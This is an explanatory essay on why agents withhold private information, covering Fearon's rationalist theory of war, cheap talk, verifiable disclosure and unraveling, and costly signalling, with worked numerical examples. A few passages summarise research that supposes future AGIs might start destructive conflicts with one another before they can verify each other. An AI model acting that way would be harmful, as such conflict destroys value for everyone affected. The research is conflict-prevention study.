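# Why agents fail to disclose private information

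## Private information and the two ways of disclosing it

In game theory, private information is anything that one party to an interaction knows, another does not, and that affects how well they do. The seller of a company knows its accounts better than any buyer. An applicant for insurance knows their own medical history, and a government knows how good its army is and how much it would suffer to keep a province. If both sides shared this information, they could often agree on better terms or avoid a breakdown that hurts them both. Yet agents regularly keep it to themselves, and since the early 1980s economists, and later political scientists, have tried to explain why.

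The agent that holds the information is the sender, and the agent that would learn it and then act is the receiver. A sender may stay silent because it cannot prove what it knows, because proving it takes a lot of resources, because it would gain nothing from sharing the information, or because the receiver could use the information against it. The sender's choice also depends heavily on the terms of disclosure. In unconditional disclosure, the sender shows the information and the receiver is then free to act as it likes. In conditional disclosure, the sender shows the information only if the receiver has bound itself to a particular agreement.

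### Fearon's puzzle

The best-known statement of the problem comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments go to war despite the losses. He argued that whatever division of territory a war ends in, the two governments could have agreed on it beforehand and avoided the loss of lives and money. Many scholars held that a government fights when it expects to gain more than it loses, but Fearon thought this didn't explain why the governments failed to reach such an agreement. Economists call an outcome ex post efficient if, once all the information is counted, no alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off. War is therefore ex post inefficient whenever fighting involves any loss, even if the winner thinks it was worth it (unless the parties enjoy fighting for its own sake).

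In Fearon's illustration, two people may keep $100 if they can agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both do better under any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

In general, let the thing in dispute be worth 1, let state A win a war with probability p, and let the two states' costs of fighting be cA and cB. If neither state likes gambling for its own sake, both would rather accept any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB than fight. This bargaining range is cA + cB wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The argument requires the disputed thing to be divisible. Fearon doubted that this was very restrictive, since states can trade one issue against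 another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska.

They may miss the range because they disagree about who would win. If both people in the $100 game were certain of victory, each would value fighting at $80, and no split could satisfy them both. But two rational agents with the same information should estimate the same odds. If their estimates differ, at least one of them must know something the other does not, and a government that understands this has reason to distrust its own estimate. Both could gain by pooling what they know. Fearon therefore concludes that ignorance does not explain war by itself, and that the cause must be whatever keeps the two sides from sharing their information.

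An essay from IGCC (2025), the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, still frames the puzzle the same way. It starts with an ideal bargain in which no war occurs and looks for what prevents that bargain. The essay traces the idea to the economist Ronald Coase, whose conditions for efficient bargaining included perfect information.

### A worked example

The failure appears in a small model from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), in which two states dispute a territory and one does not know how strong the other is. The numbers below are only for illustration.

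The territory is worth 1. State 1 offers state 2 a share of it, and state 2 either accepts or goes to war. State 2 wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. War costs each side 0.1. Game theorists call the private fact of whether state 2 is weak or strong its type. Only state 2 knows its type. State 1 has a prior belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the types before anyone acts or reveals anything. It puts the probability that state 2 is strong at 0.6.

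A weak state 2 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so it accepts any share of at least 0.2. A strong state 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so it accepts only a share of at least 0.6. State 1 therefore has two offers worth considering, 0.2 and 0.6. Both types refuse anything below 0.2, and any other offer gives away extra land without persuading another type to accept.

| State 1's offer | Against a weak state 2 (chance 0.4) | Against a strong state 2 (chance 0.6) | State 1's expected payoff |
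|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (safe) | Peace; state 1 keeps 0.4 | Peace; state 1 keeps 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 (risky) | Peace; state 1 keeps 0.8 | War; state 1 gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 |

State 1 makes the risky offer even though it thinks state 2 is probably strong, and even though the safe offer would have guaranteed peace. These choices form an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. State 1 cannot improve on its offer given what each type of state 2 accepts, and neither type can improve on its answer.

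If state 2 is strong, the resulting war destroys 0.2 of the territory's value, leaving state 1 with 0.2 and state 2 with 0.6. A peaceful split of 0.3 and 0.7 would have given each of them 0.1 more. If state 1 knew its opponent's type, it would offer 0.6 to a strong opponent and 0.2 to a weak one, never fight, and average 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. Not knowing the type therefore lowers its average payoff by 0.12, which is the chance of war (0.6) times the value that war destroys (0.2). State 2 gets 0.2 if weak and 0.6 if strong, whether or not state 1 knows its type.

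The general condition follows from comparing the two offers. Write pS and pW for the chances that a strong and a weak state 2 would win, c1 and c2 for the costs of war, and q for the chance that state 2 is strong. If state 2 turns out to be weak, the risky offer saves state 1 the difference between what the two types demand, which is pS − pW. If state 2 turns out to be strong, the risky offer brings on a war and leaves state 1 worse off than the safe offer by c1 + c2. (State 1 pays its own cost, and it also forgoes the discount that a strong state 2 would have accepted in order to avoid paying its cost.) State 1 therefore gambles when

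(1 − q)(pS − pW) > q(c1 + c2),

and rearranging gives

q < (pS − pW) / (pS − pW + c1 + c2).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, and a prior of 0.6 is just below it. Costlier wars make state 1 more careful. If fighting cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold would drop to one half and state 1 would make the safe offer, which would then be 0.5. A wider gap between the types raises the threshold, because state 1 saves more by making a lower offer to a weak opponent.

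The result also holds without uncertainty about strength. In Fearon's own version, the two states agree about who would probably win, and the first is unsure only how much the second minds the costs of fighting. The first state still runs some risk of war, provided its own costs are not too large.

The game ends at the first refusal, but adding another round of offers would not remove a weak state's temptation to pass for strong. Slantchev and Tarar wrote their article against a 2007 paper by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who argued that both sides would want to back out on the eve of war and that only an arbitrary restriction, such as this rule, stops them. The argument has some merit, because once state 2 refuses 0.2, state 1 knows it faces a strong opponent and has reason to offer 0.6. But a weak state 2 would expect the second offer. Unless waiting hurt it, it would refuse 0.2 as well,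 and state 1 would then learn nothing from the refusal.

### Talk and proof

The same temptation explains why a strong state 2 cannot solve the problem by announcing that it is strong. Such an announcement is cheap talk, meaning that state 2 loses nothing by making it and state 1 cannot check it. If state 1 believed it, a weak state 2 would make the same announcement and get 0.6 instead of 0.2, so state 1 has no reason to believe it. Fearon proved more generally that when states lose nothing by making announcements, and the challenging state does not pick at random among demands, it makes the same demand whatever its opponent announces, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken.

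Cheap talk does not always fail in this way. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, gave the example of a job candidate who knows whether her ability is high or low and would be unhappy in a job that did not match it. The employer also wants a match. She tells the truth, and the employer can believe her, because a lie would hurt her too. If she instead wanted the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer would have no reason to believe her. The territory dispute is like this second case.

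Fearon's main historical case is the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders discounted it because they knew that Russia would talk tough whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

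A state can make its words more credible by backing them with action, for instance by mobilising troops or publicly staking its reputation. Such a signal is informative only if it is burdensome or risky enough that a less determined state would not want to send it. Fearon worried that the signals that meet this condition are often the ones that create a real danger of war, so a state that signals its resolve to prevent a war may end up causing one.

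Verifiable disclosure, or proof, differs from both talk and signalling in that the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can check whatever it is shown. Audited accounts and visits by weapons inspectors are standard cases. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the usual formal definition, in which a sender of type θ may present any set of types that contains θ. Presenting the set that contains only θ is full disclosure, presenting the set of all possible types amounts to silence, and presenting anything in between is partial disclosure. Suppose a state's chance of winning might be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A state whose true figure is 0.7 could prove exactly that, or it could let inspectors see just enough of its army to establish that the figure is at least 0.5, but it could never prove that the figure is 0.3.

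If a strong state 2 in the territory example proved its strength in this way, state 1 would offer 0.6 and there would be no war. When proof is possible, silence can also look suspicious, through a chain of reasoning called unraveling. Under some conditions, this reasoning leads nearly every type to disclose.

Fearon's other case suggests why private information can be hard to disclose. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service, and it knew far more than Russia did about how the recently reformed Japanese army would fight. According to Fearon, nearly all historians who have studied the episode closely think that the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. If the Russians had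 known what the Japanese knew, they might have offered more. But a bare announcement about the quality of Japanese forces would have persuaded nobody, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Fearon conceded that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this second difficulty, in which proving a military advantage reduces it.

### Unconditional and conditional disclosure

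Revealing the plan was dangerous for Japan because Russia would have been free to act on it. The revelation might have been harmless if Russia could have bound itself in advance to a settlement and to making no military use of what it learned, but it had no way to do so in 1904. The two situations are still worth separating because the reasons for keeping quiet differ between them.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, based their account of nondisclosure on this distinction in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* Their main question was whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs), however capable, might still fight wars that left all of them worse off. They adopted Fearon's two main explanations, private information and the inability to make binding promises, and added others, such as a failure to coordinate. Their reasons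 why agents fail to disclose apply to any rational agent.

Sometimes conflict is rational for agents only while some piece of information stays hidden. For it to stay hidden, the agents must fail to disclose it both unconditionally and conditionally. A full explanation therefore has to account for both failures. Pointing out that a sender would be foolish to disclose information without getting anything in return explains only the failure to disclose unconditionally.

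Unconditional disclosure can fail because the sender cannot disclose or has no incentive to. Disclosure may be infeasible because it would take too much computation. Clifton and colleagues imagine a civilisation so complex that the only way to learn how willing it is to fight would be to run computationally intensive simulations of what it would do in various circumstances. Even a much simpler agent might be unable to convince an outsider that the information it shows is real. A sender that can disclose lacks an incentive to do so when the conditions for unraveling do not hold.

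The difference between full and partial disclosure applies to both cases, as one of their examples shows. A state's private information consists of its military strength θ, which gives it a probability p(θ) of winning a war, and information v about a secret military technology that it does not want its rival to learn. If the state can prove θ without revealing v, it has good reason to do so, and unraveling occurs. But the two may be hard to separate, because inspectors who see enough of an army to judge its strength may also see what makes it vulnerable. A state that must reveal both or neither may well prefer to reveal neither, leaving its rival to guess θ, much as state 1 did in the territory example.

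Conditional disclosure can solve this state's problem. The state discloses both θ and v on condition that the rival commits not to use its knowledge of v to do harm. The two then settle the dispute by a lottery that the disclosing state wins with probability p(θ). Each side has the same chance of winning as it would in a war, but without the destruction, so it can expect what it would have got by fighting plus the losses it avoids. Both sides must also commit in advance to accept the result, because the loser would be tempted to fight.

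Clifton and colleagues argue that unwillingness, which can prevent unconditional disclosure, does not prevent conditional disclosure. They rely on a theorem in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022). If agents can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on the commitments of the others, there is always an equilibrium with an efficient outcome. In this equilibrium, each agent reveals its type to the others and plays its part in the agreement if they have made the matching commitment. An agent that has not made it learns nothing and is punished. Clifton and colleagues conclude that when agents fail to disclose conditionally, the failure "must be due to its infeasibility", meaning that the agents lacked the means to show the information or to bind one another.

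## Why silence should reveal the secret

Conditional disclosure would matter little if senders revealed what they knew anyway, and a well-known argument implies that they often should. Suppose a sender can prove its private information free of charge, and the receiver knows this. A receiver that sees no proof will naturally infer that the information is bad. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extended this reasoning to conclude that every type reveals itself, including the worst, which the receiver identifies by its silence. An explanation of why senders keep secrets they could prove therefore has to show where this argument fails.

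### A seller with five possible qualities

A seller has an item whose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. Only the seller knows the quality. The seller can prove it at no cost, for instance with a guarantee, but cannot fake a proof. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, so an item they know is quality 4 sells for 4.

If no seller proves anything, buyers expect a quality of 3 and pay 3. A seller of quality 5 would rather prove it and get 5. Once buyers realise this, they no longer expect a silent seller to have quality 5, so they pay silent sellers less. The table shows this process repeating, with the best remaining seller removed at each step.

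| Qualities still silent | Price of silence | What the best of them gets by proving its quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each time a seller proves its quality and leaves the silent group, the average quality of the sellers who remain falls. A seller of quality 3 gains nothing from proof at the start, when silence also earns it a price of 3, but it does gain once the seller of quality 5 has left. After all the others have left, a seller of quality 1 gets 1 even if it stays silent, because buyers know what it is selling.

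These rounds are steps in a buyer's reasoning and don't have to happen one after another in a market. Grossman stressed that buyers need no experience with the seller and only have to ask which sellers would profit from saying nothing. He studied a monopolist with no repeat customers because such a seller has the strongest incentive to mislead.

Vague statements unravel in the same way. In Grossman's example, a seller offers a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples and truthfully says it holds at least six. Buyers can conclude it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven" and charged more. They assume the lowest quality consistent with what the seller has shown, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

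Grossman asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose. He argued that a ban on lying is enough if proof is free. But he told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

### Can reveal or must reveal

Unraveling can mean either that some equilibrium is fully revealing or that every equilibrium is. Only the second lets an outsider predict that the secret will be revealed.

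To check that a revealing equilibrium exists, suppose buyers always assume the lowest quality consistent with a seller's statement. A seller of quality 4 then gets 4 by proving its quality and can't get more from any other truthful statement. The same is true of the other sellers, so none gains by hiding. The buyers' beliefs are also correct, since only the seller of quality 1 has no reason to speak.

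Silence reveals a seller's quality only if two conditions hold. First, for every message, there must be some belief buyers could hold that would make it unprofitable for a seller to use that message to hide its quality. Second, each seller must be able to prove enough to distinguish itself from any seller that would like to imitate it. Here, a seller of quality 4 does just as well by proving that its quality is at least 4 as by proving that it is exactly 4.

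Every equilibrium reveals each seller's quality. If sellers of different qualities sent the same message, buyers would pay each of them a price based on the group's average quality. The best seller in the group could get a higher price by proving its quality, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

Milgrom proved the same thing using averages. Every seller can get a price equal to its own quality, so in equilibrium no seller gets less. But buyers do not overpay on average, so the average price must equal the average quality, which is 3. The prices for the five qualities are at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so they can average 3 only if each price equals the seller's quality.

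The second claim is more demanding because it requires that, in any group of types that might stay silent together, at least one would strictly gain by disclosing. Ali and colleagues point out that this fails in many settings where the receiver would take whatever the sender gained by disclosing. For example, the strong state in the territory dispute gets 0.6 whether it fights or proves its strength, unless state 1 lets it keep some of what peace saves.

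The second claim also requires a receiver that responds to evidence. Milgrom noticed that there is a Nash equilibrium in which the salesman says nothing informative and the buyer ignores all reports. Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, because the reports contain nothing the buyer could use, and better reports would not change what the buyer does. Milgrom thought this unreasonable and excluded it by using a stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, in which the buyer must act in its own interest after any report, including one it never expected to receive.

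*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that the standard result also requires a receiver that can adjust its action continuously, so that any small improvement in its beliefs benefits the sender. Suppose the law fixes the price at 2.5 and buyers can only take the item or leave it. If every seller is silent, buyers expect a quality of 3 and buy. All five sellers make the sale, and none can do better by proving anything. A revealing equilibrium still exists, in which buyers refuse any seller who stays silent, but it is no longer the only one.

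### The conditions

The five-quality example satisfies six conditions that are easy to overlook. The table shows what happens when one of them fails.

| Condition | Does a fully revealing equilibrium survive without it? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Every seller can prove its quality | No | If a seller of quality 5 cannot prove anything, it stays silent along with qualities 1 and 2, at a price of about 2.67 |
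| Proof is free | Only if the fee is low enough | With a fee above 1, a seller of quality 2 would rather pass for quality 1 than pay; with a fee between 0.5 and 1, full disclosure is an equilibrium, but so is silence by qualities 1 and 2 |
| Buyers know that the seller has proof | No | A bad seller can pass for one that has nothing to show |
| Every seller wants buyers to think its quality higher | Sometimes | It depends on which types would like to pass for which |
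| Buyers are sceptical | No | If buyers keep paying 3 for a silent seller's item, qualities 1 and 2 never disclose |
| Proof has no other use | Only if the harm is small | A seller hides good news if buyers could use the proof to hurt it by more than the higher price is worth |

Milgrom acknowledged that the third condition assumes a lot. In his model, the buyer can in effect check the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows, as well as facts about the product. He suggested that a more realistic model would make the number of facts the salesman has random and impossible to check.

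On the second condition, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, call it a common mistake to think that a positive disclosure cost always leads to some withholding. In their model, full disclosure can still occur despite a cost when very bad outcomes are common enough. Buyers then think so poorly of silent sellers that even sellers with bad news pay to disclose it.

Disclosure can also be incomplete because the receiver's attention is limited. Milgrom considered a salesman with N facts and a buyer who can take in only k of them. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. The buyer is as sceptical as before, but still doesn't learn everything.

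### Worst-case types

A seller always wants buyers to think its quality is higher, but an adviser may want the receiver to believe only a modest exaggeration. Suppose a minister is funding a project that needs 1, 2 or 3 million dollars, and only the adviser knows which. The minister wants to grant exactly what the project needs. The adviser wants the grant to be a million dollars more than that, and is worse off the further it is from that amount in either direction.

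If the project needs 1 million, the adviser would like the minister to believe it needs 2 million. Convincing the minister that it needs 3 million would be no better for the adviser than the truth, because a grant a million above what the adviser wants is as bad for the adviser as one a million below. If the project needs 2 million, the adviser would like the minister to believe it needs 3 million. If it needs 3 million, the adviser has no useful lie, since no larger figure is possible.

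Although the adviser does not always want the project to seem to need as much money as possible, the minister can still deter silence by granting only 1 million to an adviser who proves nothing. An adviser whose project needs 2 or 3 million would lose by staying silent, and one whose project needs 1 million would gain nothing.

The figure of 1 million works because it is a worst-case type, one that no other type in the group would want to pass for. *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997) uses this idea to extend Milgrom's result. It replaces the assumption that the sender always wants a higher action with weaker conditions under which a fully revealing equilibrium exists and is unique. These conditions cover the preferences in the standard model of cheap talk, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982. In that model, as with the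 adviser, the sender and receiver partly agree, but the sender wants a somewhat different action.

Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, explains which disagreements Seidmann and Winter's conditions allow. One party may always want more than the other, or the disagreement may change direction once, provided that the sender wants to seem further from the middle. In Mathis's example, a doctor diagnoses a patient, who then decides how much surgery to authorise. Both want more surgery the worse the patient's condition is, but the doctor wants less than the patient does if the patient is fairly healthy, and more if the patient is very ill. A doctor with a healthy patient therefore wants to make the patient seem even healthier, and a doctor with a sick patient wants to make the patient seem sicker. Neither doctor wants the patient to believe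 the condition is the middling one, at which doctor and patient agree on surgery, so the patient should assume that condition if the doctor is vague.

Mathis also showed that senders need not be able to prove everything. When the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver, a revealing equilibrium exists if each type can prove that it is not a lower type. To guarantee that every equilibrium is revealing, he required evidence precise enough for each type to rule out all the types it would not want the receiver to mistake it for.

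*Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) had earlier extended the argument beyond a single sender and receiver. In its model, several agents with private information can make certifiable statements before they play a game with one another. In one example, competing firms each know their own production costs and choose how much to produce. A firm earns more if its rivals think its costs are low, because they then cut their own output, expecting it to produce a lot. If a firm stays silent, its rivals should therefore assume that its costs are high. Full disclosure requires that each firm can prove its costs are no higher than they really are.

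If firms can't prove even this much, full disclosure can fail. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) finds that full disclosure can return if the sender starts out uninformed and decides privately what to learn. Incomplete evidence also makes predictions harder. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) notes that it often allows many equilibria, which differ in how the receiver would interpret messages that nobody sends.

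### Cycles

Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, found a common structure behind these results. They draw a graph showing which types would like to pass for which others. An arrow runs from type t to type s if an agent of type t gets more when everyone believes it is of type s, and acts accordingly, than when everyone knows its true type.

In the seller's graph, every arrow points from a lower quality to a higher one. The adviser's graph has two arrows, from 1 million to 2 million and from 2 million to 3 million. Neither graph has a cycle, meaning a path of arrows that leads back to its start.

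If there are no cycles, every finite group of types contains a worst-case type, which no other type in the group wants to pass for. We can find one by starting with any type in the group, moving to another type that wants to pass for it, and repeating until there is no such type. The search must end because the group is finite and, without cycles, we never return to a type we have left. Conversely, a cycle has no worst-case type, because for every member, some other member wants to pass for it.

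Hagenbach and colleagues proved that when the graph has no cycles, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if each type has its own message that no type wanting to pass for it can send. These messages don't have to prove the exact type. For example, the adviser could stay silent if the project needs 1 million, prove "2 or 3" if it needs 2 million, and prove "1 or 3" if it needs 3 million. The minister would still learn the exact figure every time. An adviser whose project needs 1 million could also send "1 or 3", but would gain nothing by passing for 3.

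The theorem also applies to committees whose members can show each other hard evidence before they vote on a proposal. Hagenbach and colleagues assume that good news about the proposal never lowers any member's opinion of it, and that the members' private information is statistically independent. If everyone votes sincerely, the graph then has no cycles under any voting rule, including unanimity and simple majority, so full disclosure is possible with enough evidence. Like the theorem, this result shows that a revealing equilibrium exists but does not rule out others.

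The main example of a cycle involves an adviser with a hidden bias. A decision-maker can choose policy A, choose policy B or keep the status quo. The adviser has evidence that favours one of the policies and privately prefers one of them, not necessarily the same one. An adviser whose preference matches the evidence is happy for the decision-maker to know everything. But an adviser who prefers A and has evidence for B would like to pass for the type that prefers B and has evidence for A, because the decision-maker would then choose A. That second type would like to pass for the first, so that the decision-maker chooses B. The arrows between the two types therefore form a cycle.

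The decision-maker therefore cannot attribute silence to a single type of adviser. If it took silence to mean that the evidence favours A, an adviser who wanted A but had evidence for B would stay silent. The same holds with A and B swapped.

Full disclosure is still possible in some versions of this example. If silence leaves the decision-maker thinking A and B are equally likely to be the better policy, it may prefer to keep the status quo. An adviser who likes the status quo even less than the policy it opposes will then show its evidence. But if the adviser prefers the status quo to the policy it opposes, or if the decision-maker would rather pick a policy at random than keep the status quo, there is no fully revealing equilibrium. The decision-maker can then at most identify the advisers whose preferences match their evidence.

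## Information that cannot be proved

Unraveling begins when a sender of the best type proves its type. If no sender can prove its type, unraveling never starts, and senders can only make claims without proof.

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives a general reason why talk often fails. Suppose every type of sender ranks the receiver's possible actions in the same order. If one message led to a better action than another, every type would send it, and the receiver would learn nothing from it. This rules out informative talk in the territory dispute, where weak and strong states both want the larger offer. Talk can fail even between two parties who want exactly the same thing, because a sender has no reason to say anything informative to a receiver who ignores every message.

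### Reasons to mislead

Fearon listed several reasons for a government to misrepresent its strength or its willingness to fight. It may exaggerate either one to win concessions or discourage later challenges. It may also hide its strength to protect a planned first strike, or hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. Because a government can have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate, a rival cannot simply assume that everything it hears is exaggerated, or that a government that says little is weak.

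Germany had a reason to hide its willingness to fight in July 1914. Its leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, expected that revealing this would make Germany look like the aggressor. He could then lose the support of the Social Democrats, and British opinion could turn against Germany. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war and pretended to go along with a conference that the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, had proposed. Fearon suggests that Grey may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

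By hiding its own plans, Germany also made it harder to learn Britain's. Being able to prove intentions would have solved only part of the problem, because Bethmann could have revealed the German promises to Austria and chose not to. Grey had nothing comparable to show that Britain would fight.

### How much talk can convey

Talk works better when the sender and receiver disagree only a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much it can then convey. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in one of the proofs, but the theorem itself was right.)

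In the standard example, suppose the minister from the previous section is funding a project that needs an amount θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 million dollars. Only the adviser knows θ. The minister wants to grant exactly θ, while the adviser wants a grant of θ + b, where b is the adviser's bias. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the actual grant and the one they want.

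The adviser cannot credibly state an exact figure. If the minister believed the figure, the adviser would add b to the true one, θ, and if the minister subtracted b to compensate, the adviser would add more. But the adviser can sometimes credibly say which of a few intervals θ lies in. The minister then grants the midpoint of that interval.

For this to be an equilibrium, an adviser whose project falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two grants. Otherwise, some advisers close to the boundary would name the wrong interval. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows that three successive boundaries x, y and z must therefore satisfy

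z = 2y − x + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The adviser's statements about expensive projects are vaguer because the adviser is tempted to exaggerate upwards.

With two intervals, x is 0 and z is 1, so the boundary between them is y = 1/2 − 2b. Suppose the adviser wants $100,000 more than the project needs, so b = 0.1 and the boundary is $300,000. The adviser gets $150,000 by saying "less than 300,000" and $650,000 by saying "more". If the project needs exactly $300,000, the adviser wants $400,000, which is $250,000 away from both grants. If it needs $290,000, the adviser wants $390,000, which is closer to the smaller grant, so the adviser tells the truth.

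Dividing the range in the middle would not work. The grants would be $250,000 and $750,000, and an adviser whose project needed $450,000 would want $550,000. The larger grant is closer to $550,000, so the adviser would exaggerate the project's needs.

As b grows, the boundary moves down until it reaches zero at b = 1/4. From then on there is no lower interval, and talk conveys nothing. A smaller bias allows more intervals. Each interval is 4b longer than the last and they must all fit into a range of length 1, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. That allows at most two intervals when b is 0.1 and seven when b is 0.01, and the minister never learns the exact figure, however small the bias.

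The adviser loses from this as well. Wolitzky notes that the minister's average loss equals the variance that remains after the adviser has spoken, and that the adviser's average loss is the same amount plus b². When b is 0.1, this gives:

| What the adviser can do | Minister's average loss | Adviser's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing informative | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Name one of two intervals | 0.031 | 0.041 |
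| Prove the exact figure | 0 | 0.010 |

An adviser who did not yet know what the project needed would therefore want to be able to prove the figure later. When the figure can be proved, an adviser with this kind of bias can reveal everything in equilibrium, so the vagueness here comes entirely from the lack of proof.

Senders can sometimes make credible comparisons even when they want the same response whatever they know. In an example Wolitzky takes from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller with two goods wants the buyer to buy one and does not care which. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent. But the seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the buyer can believe the comparison, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because the seller also gains nothing by telling the truth.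 If the seller slightly preferred to sell one of the goods, that preference might determine what it said.

### What makes information hard to prove

Resolve is hard to prove because it depends on how much leaders care about the dispute and how much suffering they will accept. Inspectors can count tanks, but they have no comparable way to measure either of these.

Intentions also cannot be proved. Sobel cites an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that talk may not help two players coordinate even when they would both do best by cooperating. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to invest in a joint project. Each gets 9 if both invest and 7 if neither does. If only one invests, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. Even a firm that plans not to invest wants its partner to invest, since it would get 8 instead of 7. Either kind of firm would promise to invest, so its partner can't tell from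 the promise what it will do.

The absence of something is hard to prove because a sender can usually hold back part of what it has. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she plays well by playing, but she cannot prove that she plays no better than that, since she may be playing badly on purpose. This matters if she wants a place in a beginners' class, but not if she wants a job in an orchestra, where she would have no reason to play worse than she can. A government faces the same difficulty when it tries to reassure a rival that it has no hidden weapons. It can display the weapons it has or show that a warehouse is empty, but neither rules out weapons stored elsewhere.

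Future behaviour is also hard to prove, because a state can show what it owns and what it currently plans but may later have good reason to change the plan. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks a rising one even though neither has private information. Both know that the rising state will demand more once it is stronger. The rising state would like to promise restraint now, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise. Disclosure would not help, because the rising state has no hidden information to disclose. It could avoid the attack by finding a way to commit itself or by giving up some of the sources of its future strength.

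Finally, a disposition may be too complex to summarise. Clifton and colleagues imagine a civilisation whose willingness to fight can be learned only through simulations that take a lot of resources. Even if the civilisation wanted to be completely open, it could not state its willingness in a short message that the receiver could check. It could hand over everything needed for the simulations, but the receiver would still need the resources to run them and would have to make sure that it was simulating the real agent.

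Clifton and colleagues also describe a version of the problem that could arise sooner. Early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or build more transparent successors. An AGI that stopped to build such successors might fall dangerously far behind its rivals if the work took a long time. These are conjectures about systems that do not yet exist, but they illustrate that an agent unable to prove its private information now might be able to do so with enough time and resources.

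### Paying to be believed

A sender without proof may still be able to signal its strength by doing something only a strong type would find worthwhile. The best-known example is Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers study to distinguish themselves from less able ones. The signal works because studying is easier for able workers.

Suppose an able worker is worth $200,000 to an employer, a less able one is worth $100,000, and studying teaches nothing useful. Each year of study costs an able worker $25,000 in money and effort, and a less able worker $50,000. If employers pay $200,000 to anyone who has studied for two years and $100,000 to everyone else, a less able worker gains nothing by studying, since the extra $100,000 would only cover the cost. An able worker who studies spends $50,000 and is left with $150,000. The employer now knows who is able, but the able worker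 has lost $50,000 that a free proof would have saved.

The waste does not shrink when less able workers are rare. If 999 workers in 1,000 were able and nobody studied, employers would pay everyone $199,900. But in the equilibrium where studying separates the two types, each able worker spends $50,000 to avoid being mistaken for the one less able worker. Sobel calls this property unreasonable and notes that some theorists have proposed definitions of equilibrium under which nobody studies in such cases.

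Wasting money would not help these workers. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* distinguishes signals like Spence's from "burned money", which costs every type the same. Both kinds of worker value the higher wage equally, so burning enough money to deter the less able would leave the more able with nothing to gain. Burned money can be informative only if the types differ in how much they value the receiver's response.

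Besides mobilising troops or staking their reputations, governments can show resolve by building weapons, signing alliances or supporting troops abroad. They can also show it by going to war. A small nation may fight a war it expects to lose to become known as hard to subjugate, and Fearon gives Finland and the Chechens as possible examples. A rising state may fight to show that it is stronger than others realise. In these cases, states accept losses that an agreement would have avoided because they have no less destructive way to be believed.

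Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information without costly signals. If so, costly signalling explains how people convey information in some difficult cases but explains little about ordinary conversation, where interests often overlap enough for talk alone to convey information.

### Does hidden information have to cause war?

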